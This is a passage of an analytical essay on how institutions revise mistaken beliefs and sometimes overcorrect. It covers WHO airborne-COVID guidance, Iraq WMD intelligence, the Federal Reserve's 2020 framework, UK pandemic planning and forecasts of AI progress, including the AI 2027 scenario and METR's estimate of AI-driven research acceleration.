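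There was already some evidence against the WHO's position. Infections among health workers in Wuhan had dropped sharply once hospitals took full airborne precautions, although other precautions may have improved at the same time. Researchers had found the virus's genetic material on air vents in hospital rooms, but this did not show that the virus there could still infect anyone.

The best-known early evidence for airborne spread came from a choir in Washington State. On 10 March, 61 members of the Skagit Valley Chorale, one of whom had symptoms, practised indoors for two and a half hours. Of the other 60, 52 later had confirmed or probable COVID-19, and two singers died. Aerosol scientists thought it very unlikely that one person had infected so many others in an evening by spraying droplets on them or touching them. But the singers had sat close together and shared snacks, so people who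 already believed in droplet spread could use it to explain at least part of the outbreak.

In July 2020 an appeal backed by 239 scientists urged public health agencies to recognise airborne transmission. Jimenez and colleagues and Randall and colleagues describe most of the changes in official wording, which took more than two years:

| Date | Organisation | Change |
|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | WHO | Accepts that airborne spread is possible but considers it unlikely |
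| September 2020 | CDC | Accepts airborne spread on its website, then removes the text three days later |
| October 2020 | CDC | Starts using "airborne" or "aerosol" |
| November 2020 | WHO | Promotes ventilation without explaining why |
| April 2021 | WHO | Says that transmission through aerosols is important, but avoids "airborne" |
| May 2021 | CDC | Says that inhaling aerosols is important |
| December 2021 | WHO | Uses "airborne" on a web page |
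| July 2022 | UK expert panel | Has high confidence that the evidence supports airborne transmission |

The WHO made the December change by quietly editing the page two days before Christmas, as Lewis (2022) reported in *Why the WHO took two years to say COVID is airborne*. Neither the WHO nor the CDC ran a major campaign to publicise the new position, so many people who had learned the old advice had no reason to think it was out of date.

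### Committees, standards of proof and costs

According to Randall and colleagues, the WHO's infection-control committee had several experts on handwashing but none on airborne transmission. No one on the committee would have recognised the 5-micron boundary as a mistake.

The two sides also disagreed about what counts as proof. Aerosol scientists reasoned from the physics of exhaled breath and from outbreaks that were hard to explain by droplets. Infection-control specialists gave more weight to clinical trials and contact tracing. Contact tracing can show that two people stood close together, but not whether one inhaled the virus or was hit by a droplet.

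A WHO-commissioned review of airborne transmission considered only whether researchers had found live virus in the air. Jimenez and colleagues object that nobody had managed this for tuberculosis, measles or chickenpox, which the WHO accepted as airborne. In Britain, the Covid-19 Airborne Transmission Alliance, which campaigned for better protection of health workers, similarly complains that the group writing the UK's hospital guidance looked for randomised trials of airborne spread but produced no evidence for its own droplet assumption (CATA, 2025). A strict standard of proof is reasonable, but applying it to only one of two rival explanations leaves the other untested.

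Admitting airborne spread would also have been expensive. Hospitals would have needed many more respirators, better ventilation and more isolation rooms that keep contaminated air from escaping, and they might have faced legal claims from staff. Jimenez and colleagues suspect that agencies were reluctant because of these costs and because they were embarrassed about having called the idea misinformation. They quote an unnamed government adviser who wanted an approach that would let officials "save face", though one anonymous remark is weak evidence of what motivated whole organisations.

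### The officials' defence

The UK Health Security Agency, successor to the body that advised on infection control in 2020, defended the early guidance in its closing statement to the UK's pandemic inquiry. UKHSA (2025) argues that officials facing a new virus had to start from what they knew about similar ones, and that early Chinese research pointed to spread by droplets and contact. Officials knew from the beginning that airborne spread was possible, but not how much it contributed. On this account, the evidence built up gradually, and there was no single moment when it became clear that they should change their position.

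May Chu, an epidemiologist quoted in Nature's report on the delay, says that the WHO tends to be conservative to avoid giving out information that later proves wrong. This is a good reason for not announcing in March 2020 that the virus was airborne, but it does not excuse the WHO's announcement that the virus wasn't airborne. A cautious statement would have said that the main route of transmission was unknown.

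Susan Hopkins, UKHSA's chief medical adviser, denied that supplies of respirators had influenced the early mask advice. Some people have defended the advice by saying that respirators were scarce, but UKHSA does not. The first British guidance, based on rules for the related MERS virus, recommended respirators. On 19 March 2020 officials stopped classing COVID-19 as a "high consequence" disease, which allowed hospitals to use different equipment for different treatments. The timing made campaigners suspicious. UKHSA attributes the reclassification to accumulating evidence, but nobody had ruled out airborne spread by then, so a lack of proof that it occurred cannot by itself explain why officials relaxed the mask advice.

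Scarcity would have been a sound reason to give respirators first to the staff at greatest risk. Officials could have said so openly and treated how the virus spreads as a separate question.

### Why outsiders made the repair

Jimenez and colleagues attribute the change to evidence that accumulated over about a year. People in quarantine hotels caught the virus from others without coming close to them, and hospital staff caught it despite wearing surgical masks and eye protection. Distancing, handwashing and disinfection had failed to control the pandemic. More contagious variants then made airborne outbreaks easier to identify. The agencies explained so little that it is hard to know which of these mattered most, or how much they were responding to public criticism.

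The WHO changed its advice before it changed its stated beliefs, promoting ventilation five months before it called aerosols important. Around the time it made that second change, a senior official told an interviewer that "the reason we're promoting ventilation is that this virus can be airborne", but also said the organisation avoided the word "airborne".

After 2008, economists revised their own models by adding banks but kept the core. The revised account of how respiratory viruses spread came from chemists, engineers and other outsiders, and it changed both the core assumption and the advice that followed from it. If people inhale the virus, it makes sense to open windows, filter the air, meet outdoors and wear masks that fit, and less sense to spend heavily on disinfecting surfaces. The outsiders had an advantage because they already studied how particles move through air, a subject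 that infection-control specialists had neglected because they thought it hardly mattered.

Outsiders are often wrong, and agencies cannot adopt every theory they propose. These outsiders deserved more attention than most because their view, unlike the droplet assumption, implied that people would infect others across badly ventilated rooms, which then happened repeatedly. Newcomers in the life sciences often seem to have to wait for a field's leaders to leave, but these outsiders did not, perhaps because the pandemic let them argue in public.

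### New terms and hospital rules by 2026

The World Health Organization's *Global technical consultation report on proposed terminology for pathogens* (2024) drops the 5-micron division between droplets and aerosols. It uses "infectious respiratory particles" for particles of every size, and it describes diseases as spreading "through the air" whether people inhale the particles or the particles land directly on the mouth, nose or eyes. Under these terms, inhalation at close range counts as airborne transmission.

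The new terms do not specify how much each route contributes to a particular disease. Jimenez and colleagues consider COVID-19 predominantly airborne, and *Airborne transmission of respiratory viruses*, a review by Wang and colleagues, suggests that the same may be true of several other respiratory viruses. UKHSA still says that the dominant route is uncertain, and would rather focus on ventilation and separating infected people than argue about particle sizes. That is sensible for many buildings, but the umbrella phrase "through the air" is too broad to help a nurse leaning over a patient decide whether to wear a respirator.

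In March 2026 the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 3 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* called the initial hospital guidance "flawed" because it had not properly considered airborne spread. The inquiry wants a group ready to write such guidance at the start of the next pandemic, with experts on how viruses spread as well as clinicians. Its *Impact of Covid-19 pandemic on healthcare systems in the 4 nations* says the group should allow for each plausible route until there is enough evidence to rule it out. This would reverse the burden of proof, which had fallen on those who challenged the droplet assumption.

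The government published the *UK government response to the Covid-19 Inquiry Module 3 report* in September 2026. Campaigners had wanted the inquiry to go further. The British Occupational Hygiene Society, a professional body for workplace health, published an article titled *COVID-19 Inquiry Report Leaves UK Unprepared for Future Airborne Threats, Experts Warn*. A rule that covers every plausible route of transmission will require large numbers of respirators early in a pandemic, when they are hardest to buy. Respirators protect people only if they fit, so the inquiry also told governments and hospitals to increase the number of staff qualified to test the fit.

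## Correcting too far for the last failure

The UK inquiry recommends that hospitals treat every new virus as airborne until someone rules that out. Hospitals that do this will sometimes buy respirators that nobody needed, though the precaution may well be worth the money. But people who have just made a serious mistake often guard against repeating it without asking how much more likely the opposite mistake becomes. Their revision can then fit the last error so closely that it overcorrects.

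### Misses and false alarms

Suppose analysts score cases from 0 to 100 by how strongly the evidence points to a secret weapons programme, and warn the government about any case that scores above 50. Out of 1,000 cases, 100 involve a real programme. Those 100 score 60 on average, and the other 900 score 40 on average. The scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10.

| Rule | Real programmes missed | False alarms |
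|---|---|---|
| Warn above 50 | 16 | 143 |
| Warn above 45 | 7 | 278 |
| Warn above 40 | 2 | 450 |
| Better evidence, warn above 55 | 7 | 60 |

Lowering the threshold from 50 to 45 adds about 15 false alarms for each miss it prevents, and lowering it further to 40 adds about 39 for each additional miss prevented. In the last row, better evidence has raised the average score of real programmes to 70. The analysts can then raise the threshold and still make fewer errors of both kinds.

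The right threshold depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Officials who have just lived through a disastrous miss are likely to consider misses worse than they did before. They may be right if the disaster showed them harm they had underestimated. But if it only made the harm easier to imagine, they have no good reason to move the threshold.

Analysts can also overcorrect by inflating the probability they report. A government might decide to act on any probability above 10%, setting the threshold low because missing a real programme does more harm than a false alarm. If an analyst believes the chance of a real programme is 8% but reports 20% to be safe, the government will act when it should not, because the analyst has added caution that the threshold already includes.

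An error in the opposite direction doesn't prove that anyone overcorrected. With the first rule in the table, about 90% of errors are false alarms, so the next error after a miss will probably be a false alarm even if the analysts change nothing. Identifying an overcorrection requires looking at what the analysts changed and why.

### Iraq in 1991 and 2002

US intelligence agencies made opposite errors about the same country eleven years apart:

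| | Before the 1991 Gulf War | October 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Iraq's programme was further along than the agencies thought | The agencies thought Iraq was rebuilding a programme that it had ended |
| Chemical weapons | Iraq had storage sites that the agencies had not identified | The agencies believed in a stockpile that did not exist |

Inspectors discovered the extent of Iraq's nuclear programme after the 1991 war. The WMD Commission describes the analysts as shaken by their errors and determined not to repeat them. Through the 1990s they assumed that Iraq had kept its expertise, its ability to produce chemical and biological weapons, and large stocks of chemical agents. They also expected it to speed up this work as soon as the inspectors left. Saddam's obstruction of the inspectors strengthened these beliefs, and the attacks of September 2001 reminded analysts how dangerous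 it could be to underestimate an enemy.

Much of this learning was sound. A government that has hidden a weapons programme once is more likely than most to do it again, especially under the same leader. But analysts came to hold these reasonable assumptions too firmly, accepting doubtful reports that supported them and explaining away reports that contradicted them. Most of the errors had reached policymakers well before October 2002, so the rush to write the estimate can't have caused them.

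Once analysts expected Iraq to hide its weapons, they took a search that found nothing as a sign of successful hiding. Suppose a search has a 40% chance of finding evidence if the weapons exist, and a 5% chance of seeming to find it if they don't. An empty search is then about 1.6 times as likely if there are no weapons (95%) as if there are (60%). An analyst who starts out 90% sure the weapons exist should drop to 85% after one empty search and 47% after five, if the searches are independent. Even if she thinks Iraq hides things so well that a search would find evidence of the weapons only 10% of the time, five empty searches should lower her confidence to 87%.

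Analysts who expect concealment can therefore give an empty search almost no weight, but they cannot reasonably count it as evidence that the weapons exist. American analysts had made a similar mistake about Iran in 1978. They assumed that the shah would crack down if the unrest was serious, and took his failure to do so as a sign that he was in control.

The commission judged in hindsight that these experiences "contributed decisively" to the 2002 estimate. But the agencies had so little good intelligence that even analysts with no embarrassing memories would have had to rely on Saddam's past behaviour, which is a simpler explanation for part of the error. The memory of 1991 better explains why the agencies were so sure.

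### The Federal Reserve's 2020 strategy

After the 2008 crisis the Federal Reserve kept its interest rate near zero for seven years, and inflation still tended to fall short of its 2% target. In the late 2010s unemployment fell very low without causing much inflation. In August 2020 the Fed adopted a strategy designed for those conditions.

Inflation passed 2% in March 2021, but the Fed did not raise its rate until March 2022, when inflation was 6.9%. It peaked at 7.1% that June, according to Brookings' *Symposium on the Federal Reserve’s monetary policy framework review* (2024). The economists Romer and Romer (2024), in *Did the Federal Reserve’s 2020 Policy Framework Limit Its Response to Inflation?*, went through the Fed's statements, minutes and speeches to find out which parts of the strategy had caused the delay. The two best-known changes come first in this table:

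| Change in 2020 | Did it delay the Fed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| After a long period below 2%, aim for inflation moderately above 2% for a while | Hardly | By May 2021 inflation had averaged an annual rate of 3.8% since the strategy began, so it had already met this aim |
| Respond when employment is below its maximum level, but not when it is above | Hardly | Officials did not think employment had risen above the maximum |
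| Aim for a stronger labour market than before | Yes, the most | Officials would not raise the rate until they had achieved it |
| Respond to results and not to forecasts | Yes | Officials waited even when they expected to reach their goals soon |

"Maximum employment" is a legal goal of the Fed, and officials decide what level that is. They used to weigh it against their inflation goal, but in September 2020 they promised to keep interest rates near zero until both conditions were met: employment had reached its maximum, and inflation had reached 2% and was on course to exceed it for some time. In December 2021 they agreed that inflation had more than met its condition, and most of them thought maximum employment could be close, but they still left rates near zero. Since a change in interest rates takes many months to affect prices, this meant stimulating the economy well after it had stopped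 needing help.

*Did the Fed Do What It Said?* (Cardamone, Consolvo and colleagues, 2025) reaches a different conclusion about average inflation. The paper estimated how the Fed's rate responded to the latest month's inflation and to the average over 18 months. From 1984 to 2019, the rate responded to the latest figure and hardly at all to the average. From August 2020 to May 2025, it responded to the average and hardly at all to the latest figure.

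An average responds slowly, so if inflation jumps from 2% to 5% and stays there, the 18-month average is only 3% after six months. Cardamone and colleagues calculate that if the Fed had kept its earlier habits, it would have started raising rates much sooner and stopped at a lower peak. They use the actual path of inflation, although earlier rate rises would have changed it. In a simple model of the economy, they find that responding to the average makes inflation worse after a surge in demand but works better after a rise in firms' costs. Economists still disagree about how much each contributed to inflation after the pandemic, and the new strategy provided only 57 months of data, so Cardamone and colleagues call their evidence on inflation suggestive.

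The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. If the Fed was waiting for more jobs, it would have raised rates only after inflation had been high for some time, and in a statistical test that could look like a response to average inflation. But officials may have had reasons other than the stated ones Romer and Romer rely on.

Coulter, Duncan and Martínez-García estimate in *Flexible Average Inflation Targeting* that US inflation from August 2020 to February 2022 was on average 1.18 percentage points higher than would have been expected had the strategy not changed. The working-paper version attributes about half a point per quarter to average inflation targeting. The first figure probably overstates the effect of the strategy, because other things also set the United States apart in those months, including very large government payments to households.

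### The forecasts that inflation would fade

The Fed also had a bad forecast, which could have delayed its rate increases under any strategy. In June 2021 its policymakers' median forecast was that inflation would be 3.4% over 2021 and only slightly above 2% in the next two years. If inflation is going to fade by itself, raising rates slows the economy unnecessarily. Gourio and Sarma, in *Forecasting inflation during the pandemic*, found that households, professional forecasters and Fed policymakers all made large errors in 2020–24, with an average error about three times as large as before the pandemic.

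*A Roadmap for the Federal Reserve's 2025 Review* (Leduc, Paulson and colleagues, 2025) points out that inflation also surged in most other countries, whose central banks had different strategies. The Fed's strategy therefore can't have been the main cause, though it may have made the surge worse. William English, a former senior Fed economist, thinks that without the new strategy and the September promise, the Fed would probably have started raising rates in autumn 2021, about six months earlier than it did.

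The forecasts explain the Fed's inaction in the summer of 2021 better than its inaction in December, when officials already expected to meet both conditions. The strategy and the forecasts may also both have been based on the years before the pandemic, when low unemployment did little to raise prices. The Fed's chair, Jerome Powell, cited this weak link when he defended the strategy, and economists who expected it to continue would have underestimated inflation.

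Charles Evans, who ran the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago until 2023, defends the strategy. He argues that it did not stop officials from raising rates sharply once they had decided to, as they did from March 2022. That is true, but critics object that the strategy made officials slower to decide.

### What the central banks changed next

In August 2025 the Fed dropped both best-known changes, along with its warning that rates would often be stuck near zero. Brookings' *The Fed does listen* sets out the old and new wording. The strategy is now meant to work "across a broad range of economic conditions", and when the goals for jobs and inflation conflict, officials are to take a balanced approach. Powell said the idea of a deliberate, moderate overshoot of inflation had "proved irrelevant".

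The Fed may have discarded something useful when it dropped average inflation targeting. Romer and Romer had recommended keeping it for periods when interest rates are stuck near zero, because they thought it had done no harm. Evans worried that many of the proposed changes would make it harder to fight the next recession in which rates are near zero. But according to Leduc and colleagues, the Fed's staff found that well-designed forward guidance, meaning promises about future rates, can provide most of the same benefit as average targeting.

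The Fed then stopped giving forward guidance. Kevin Warsh, who became chair in May 2026, removed it from the policy statement in June. The Straits Times' *Warsh kicks off new Fed era with sweeping review* (2026) reports that he called it not "well suited" to current conditions. With inflation well above target, this is reasonable. But if rates fall to zero again, the Fed will have neither average targeting nor the tool that was supposed to replace it, unless it brings one back.

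Warsh also set up five task forces, one of which will reconsider how the Fed understands and responds to inflation. In September 2026 the Fed raised its rate to between 3.75% and 4%. Inflation had probably been around 3.6% in August. Harker (2026), in *The Fed Chair Picked a Side. The Committee Should Write It Down*, argues that the Fed now puts stable prices first when its goals conflict and should say so in writing. Doing so would make its decisions easier to predict, but it would also repeat part of the mistake of 2020 by writing current priorities into a long-term strategy.

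Warsh's plan to discuss strategy more often may be a better protection. According to the Federal Reserve's October *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference Opening Statement* (2026), one meeting in 2027 will deal only with strategy, and he expects two in 2028. The Fed's own forecasts will not help those discussions much, because policymakers' median inflation projections for two and three years ahead are almost always about 2%, which is the Fed's target, as Steil and Schuster (2026) show in *Why the Fed’s Published Inflation Forecasts Are Meaningless—Or Worse*.

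Britain had a worse surge, with consumer prices rising 11.1% in the year to October 2022. The Bank of England asked Ben Bernanke, who had led the Fed during the 2008 crisis, to review its forecasting. His April 2024 report found that the Bank's recent errors were large but similar to those of other central banks, and probably unavoidable in the circumstances. He still criticised its outdated software and its main model, which had serious faults that staff had been working around. He wanted the Bank to replace both, study its errors routinely and publish alternative scenarios alongside its main forecast.

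None of Bernanke's main recommendations pushes the forecasts up or down, so they carry less risk of overcorrection than telling economists to worry more about inflation. The scenarios could still become one-sided if the Bank keeps choosing ones in which inflation is too high.

### Pandemic plans built around influenza

The UK pandemic inquiry's first report, published in July 2024, found that the government had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The government's main plan dated from 2011 and covered only influenza. Planners had concentrated on coping with a pandemic's effects and had given too little thought to preventing its spread. The 2017 public risk register estimated that an influenza pandemic could kill up to 750,000 people, but that a new infectious disease could kill only up to 100.

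This looks more like neglect of the alternatives than overcorrection. Influenza had caused the pandemics of 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009, so it deserved a high priority, and planners had not recently been caught unprepared for one. If anything, the 2009 swine flu was less severe than officials had feared. That July they planned for up to 65,000 British deaths, but fewer than 500 people died. The natural lesson was to react less strongly to the next influenza pandemic, which would not lead anyone to ignore other viruses.

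In 2016, officials held an exercise about an outbreak of MERS, a dangerous coronavirus, and discussed quarantine and contact tracing. But they did not revise the 2011 plan to include what they had learned.

South Korea did fit its plans to a recent failure, and benefited. After an outbreak of MERS killed 38 people there in 2015, the government made it easier to approve new tests in an emergency and expanded its ability to trace contacts. Both changes helped in 2020. But the country was fortunate that the next pandemic virus was another coronavirus. Contact tracing works less well against influenza, which passes from one person to the next more quickly.

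Planners who have neglected alternatives need to consider more kinds of event, while those who have overcorrected need to give more weight to the opposite error. The inquiry recommended that the government do the former by planning for a wider range of scenarios and bringing in outsiders to challenge its assumptions. British planners could still overcorrect by preparing mainly for another COVID-19.

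### How to recognise an overcorrection

The best check is to test a revision on cases of the opposite kind before adopting it. Romer and Romer looked for periods since 1967 when the Fed's staff expected unemployment to be well below its normal long-run rate:

| Period | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| 1967–1970 | Inflation |
| 1972–1973 | Inflation |
| 1978 | Inflation |
| 1988 | Inflation |
| 1996–2000 | Technology boom and crash |
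| 2017–2018 | Nothing |

The Fed designed its 2020 strategy just after the only period without a serious problem. Six periods is a small sample, and for the years before 1989 the economists had to use later estimates of normal unemployment, which may exaggerate the link with inflation. Even so, officials could have made much the same comparison in 2020, which would have given them reason to doubt that a very strong labour market was safe. Before the 2025 revision, the Fed's staff compared strategies using models that included both shocks that raise demand and shocks that raise costs.

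Another test for overcorrection is whether a revision improves the evidence or only changes how readily people act on it. When CIA collectors began telling analysts how many separate sources they had, the change helped against both misses and false alarms. The Fed's staff made a similar change after 2021. *Retrospective on the Federal Reserve Board Staff's Inflation Forecast Errors since 2019* (Peneva, Rudd and Villar, 2025) reports that the staff began using new data on imbalances between supply and demand. According to Leduc and colleagues, the staff also warned that measures useful in the pandemic may be less so in normal times, a kind of warning that people who are overcorrecting seldom add.

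Sometimes a community has good reason to accept more errors of one kind to prevent errors of another. It should then say how many it will accept and count both kinds, because the people who made the change will mostly notice the errors it prevents.

A sound revision also specifies when experts should depart from it. The analysts working on Iraq never settled what evidence would change their minds. The Fed said it could depart from its 2020 promise if risks emerged, but it did not specify which risks, and it never used the exception. Evans suggests "escape thresholds", which would let the Fed raise rates once inflation passed a stated level. A threshold of 3%, for example, would have released the Fed from its promise when the figures for April 2021 came out, almost a year before it raised rates.

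## Forecasts of AI progress that failed, and how forecasters revised them

AI forecasters have had to revise their forecasts much faster than the Federal Reserve revised its 2020 strategy, which took five years to replace. One group published three sets of new dates between April and November 2026. Since 2022, most forecasts of AI capabilities have predicted slower progress than occurred. A few predicted faster progress, and some forecasters made both mistakes within about a year.

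### The 2022 Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped found, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. They estimated the risk of human extinction by 2100 and answered questions that the organisers could check within a few years. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams, some of which mixed the two groups. The organisers rewarded both accuracy and persuasive arguments.

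Months of debate persuaded hardly anyone. By the end, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. Ezra Karger, Tetlock and colleagues, who reported the results in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), were puzzled that the debate had produced so little agreement.

In 2025 the institute checked the short-term forecasts. Three concerned standard tests: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth concerned the Olympiad gold medal that Christiano and Yudkowsky had bet on. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to AI doing as well as it did by mid-2025.

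| Result | Superforecasters | Experts | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. But faster progress in language models could have produced all four results, so they should count as roughly one piece of evidence, with a ratio closer to 2 or 4 to 1. They are also weak evidence about who is right on extinction, which depends on how AI systems will behave and how people will respond, as well as on how capable the systems become.

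### A panel, a survey and one forecaster's score

The institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly asks AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public for forecasts. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, joined it in August 2025. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared his own and other people's forecasts with what had happened by October 2026.

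| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
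| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined yearly revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

On the first two questions, Todd was more optimistic about AI than most of the panel, so the typical forecast was worse than his. The panel also made these forecasts after the Olympiad result, when superforecasters could already have learned that AI was improving faster than they thought.

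Todd says two mistakes led him to underestimate AI progress. First, AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, but in early 2025 he could not tell whether that would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. The new trend continued. Second, he expected test scores to rise by equal steps rather than equal proportions. If one score doubles from 2% to 4%, equal steps would take a score of 10% to 12%, while equal proportions would take it to 20%. Expecting equal proportions has worked better at low scores, although no score can keep doubling as it nears 100%. Todd says he corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts then improved.

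In December 2024 a survey asked more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. The median answer was about 2054. OpenAI published a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026.

A median date does not show how unlikely the researchers thought an early solution was. If they thought the chance was the same every year, a median of 2054 would imply a probability of about 4% by September 2026. Todd had given such a solution a 7% chance by December 2027, for a Brier score of 0.86. He had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. Correcting that belief required him to reconsider what kind of thing AI can do, not just predict faster progress.

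Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, that AI experts did better, and that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Advances the leaders promised within six months typically took six to 18. Their record deserves some weight because they know about models they have not released. But the ranking covers a single 18-month stretch of fast progress, so anyone who always predicts fast progress would have ranked well.

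Other forecasts were too fast. Respondents to a 2025 survey expected AI to score 88% by the end of the year on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, but the best score was 81%. That August, the alignment researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that he had seen reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress that year. If they had been right, AI might already have been succeeding at eight-hour programming tasks half the time. He judged that progress had instead been perhaps 50% faster than usual, with no very large jumps. By April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reported strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, mainly because of models trained to reason at length before answering.

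### Grading the "AI 2027" scenario

The AI Futures Project, a small American forecasting group, has published its revisions in unusual detail. Its *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) describes a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and soon far surpasses people at everything. Many readers took this as a forecast that it would happen that year. The group later added a note stating that 2027 was the single most likely year, but that its members' median dates were later. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* gave Daniel Kokotajlo's median as 2028 and suggested reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario.

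In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo measured how fast events were moving compared with the AI 2027 scenario. If the scenario had something happening after 10 months and it took 15, the pace would be 67%. The average pace across categories of prediction was about 65%.

The figure depends a lot on the method of counting. Averaging individual predictions instead of categories gave 75%. On the length of programming tasks that AI could complete, progress was at 104% of the pace the group had intended to forecast, but only 66% of the pace on a graph it had published with an error. Revenue was slightly ahead of the story. AI's speed-up of AI research was one of the measures that lagged, partly because Lifland and Kokotajlo now thought the speed-up had been smaller at the start than they had assumed. In November the same measure would cause the group's biggest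 revision.

The story did worse on politics and public opinion. As far as the AI Futures Project knew, the Chinese government had not merged the country's AI projects by summer 2026. The group says its biggest error was its forecast of public interest in AI, though it suspects that the survey it chose was a poor measure. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds the same pattern in Kokotajlo's earlier forecasts and warns that a good record of forecasting AI's abilities may not carry over to forecasts about politics or the economy.

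### New numbers in April, new methods in August

The group mainly forecasts three milestones. AI reaches the first, the *automated coder*, when a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write software. It reaches the second, the *superhuman AI researcher*, when the company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. The third is AI that equals or beats top experts at virtually every mental task.

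Until August 2026, the group predicted when the automated coder would arrive from the length of programming tasks that AI can usually complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. METR, an independent evaluator, estimates that length. The forecasters estimated how often it doubles and how long it would have to be for AI to reach the automated coder milestone.

In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) changed both the doubling time and the required task length. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, citing better data and newer models. If ten doublings remained, that change alone would bring the forecast date forward by 15 months. He also lowered the required length from three years to one because Anthropic's new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. That removes about 1.6 doublings, or another six months.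 His median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

Data supported the change in doubling time, but nobody had measured the required length, which is how long a task AI must manage before it can replace a programmer. That length is a guess, and a forecaster who lowers it after seeing an impressive model can produce almost any date. The group acknowledged the problem in August in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), which says it is unclear which length would be enough, or whether any would. They added two other ways of estimating when the automated coder will arrive, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other, which they preferred, on how much AI speeds up programmers.

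The simplest version of their preferred method takes the speed-up minus one, which is zero when AI gives no help, and assumes that it doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the excess doubled every five months, and that a 20-fold speed-up would mark the automated coder. The excess therefore had to rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The result depends heavily on the starting values:

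| Speed-up in August 2026 | Doubling time | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 2 times | 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| 4 times | 5 months | September 2027 |
| 1.2 times | 5 months | May 2029 |

The first row is Kokotajlo's own case. The 4 in the third row is the average answer in an Anthropic staff survey, and the 1.2 in the last row is the top of the range from a METR experiment.

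No one knows which starting value is right. METR (2026) found its experiment unreliable because many developers refused to take part if they had to do some tasks without AI, which probably made AI look less useful than it was. It then surveyed people instead. In May METR (2026) reported a median speed-up of three times but a gain of only 1.4 to two times in the value of the work, and suspected that even those answers were too high. Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021–24, and from this Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, inferred that AI had more than doubled researchers' effective output. His estimate assumes the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with him.

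The three methods gave similar dates in August. Kokotajlo's median moved to November 2027 and Lifland's to January 2030, and Lifland put only a 10% chance on arrival before June 2027. The group found the agreement between the methods somewhat encouraging. But the same people chose the numbers for all three, and they admit they may have unconsciously picked ones that supported what they already believed. The agreement is therefore weak evidence, as was the agreement among the epidemic models that shared an error.

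### METR's estimate of acceleration at Anthropic

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people and included about 15 interviews and a review of internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times.

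The published figure comes from an index that combines scores on many tests. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other companies' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. The earlier Anthropic scores may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to the tests than its rivals do.

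METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration but called this estimate substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the change, and it found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions. In a separate review of Anthropic's August risk report (METR 2026), it thought the company's models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold for AI R&D acceleration in July.

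A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger speed-up for the researchers themselves. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works it out in steps:

1. Models improve through better methods and through more computing power for training. If the second has not sped up, methods must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast to double the total.
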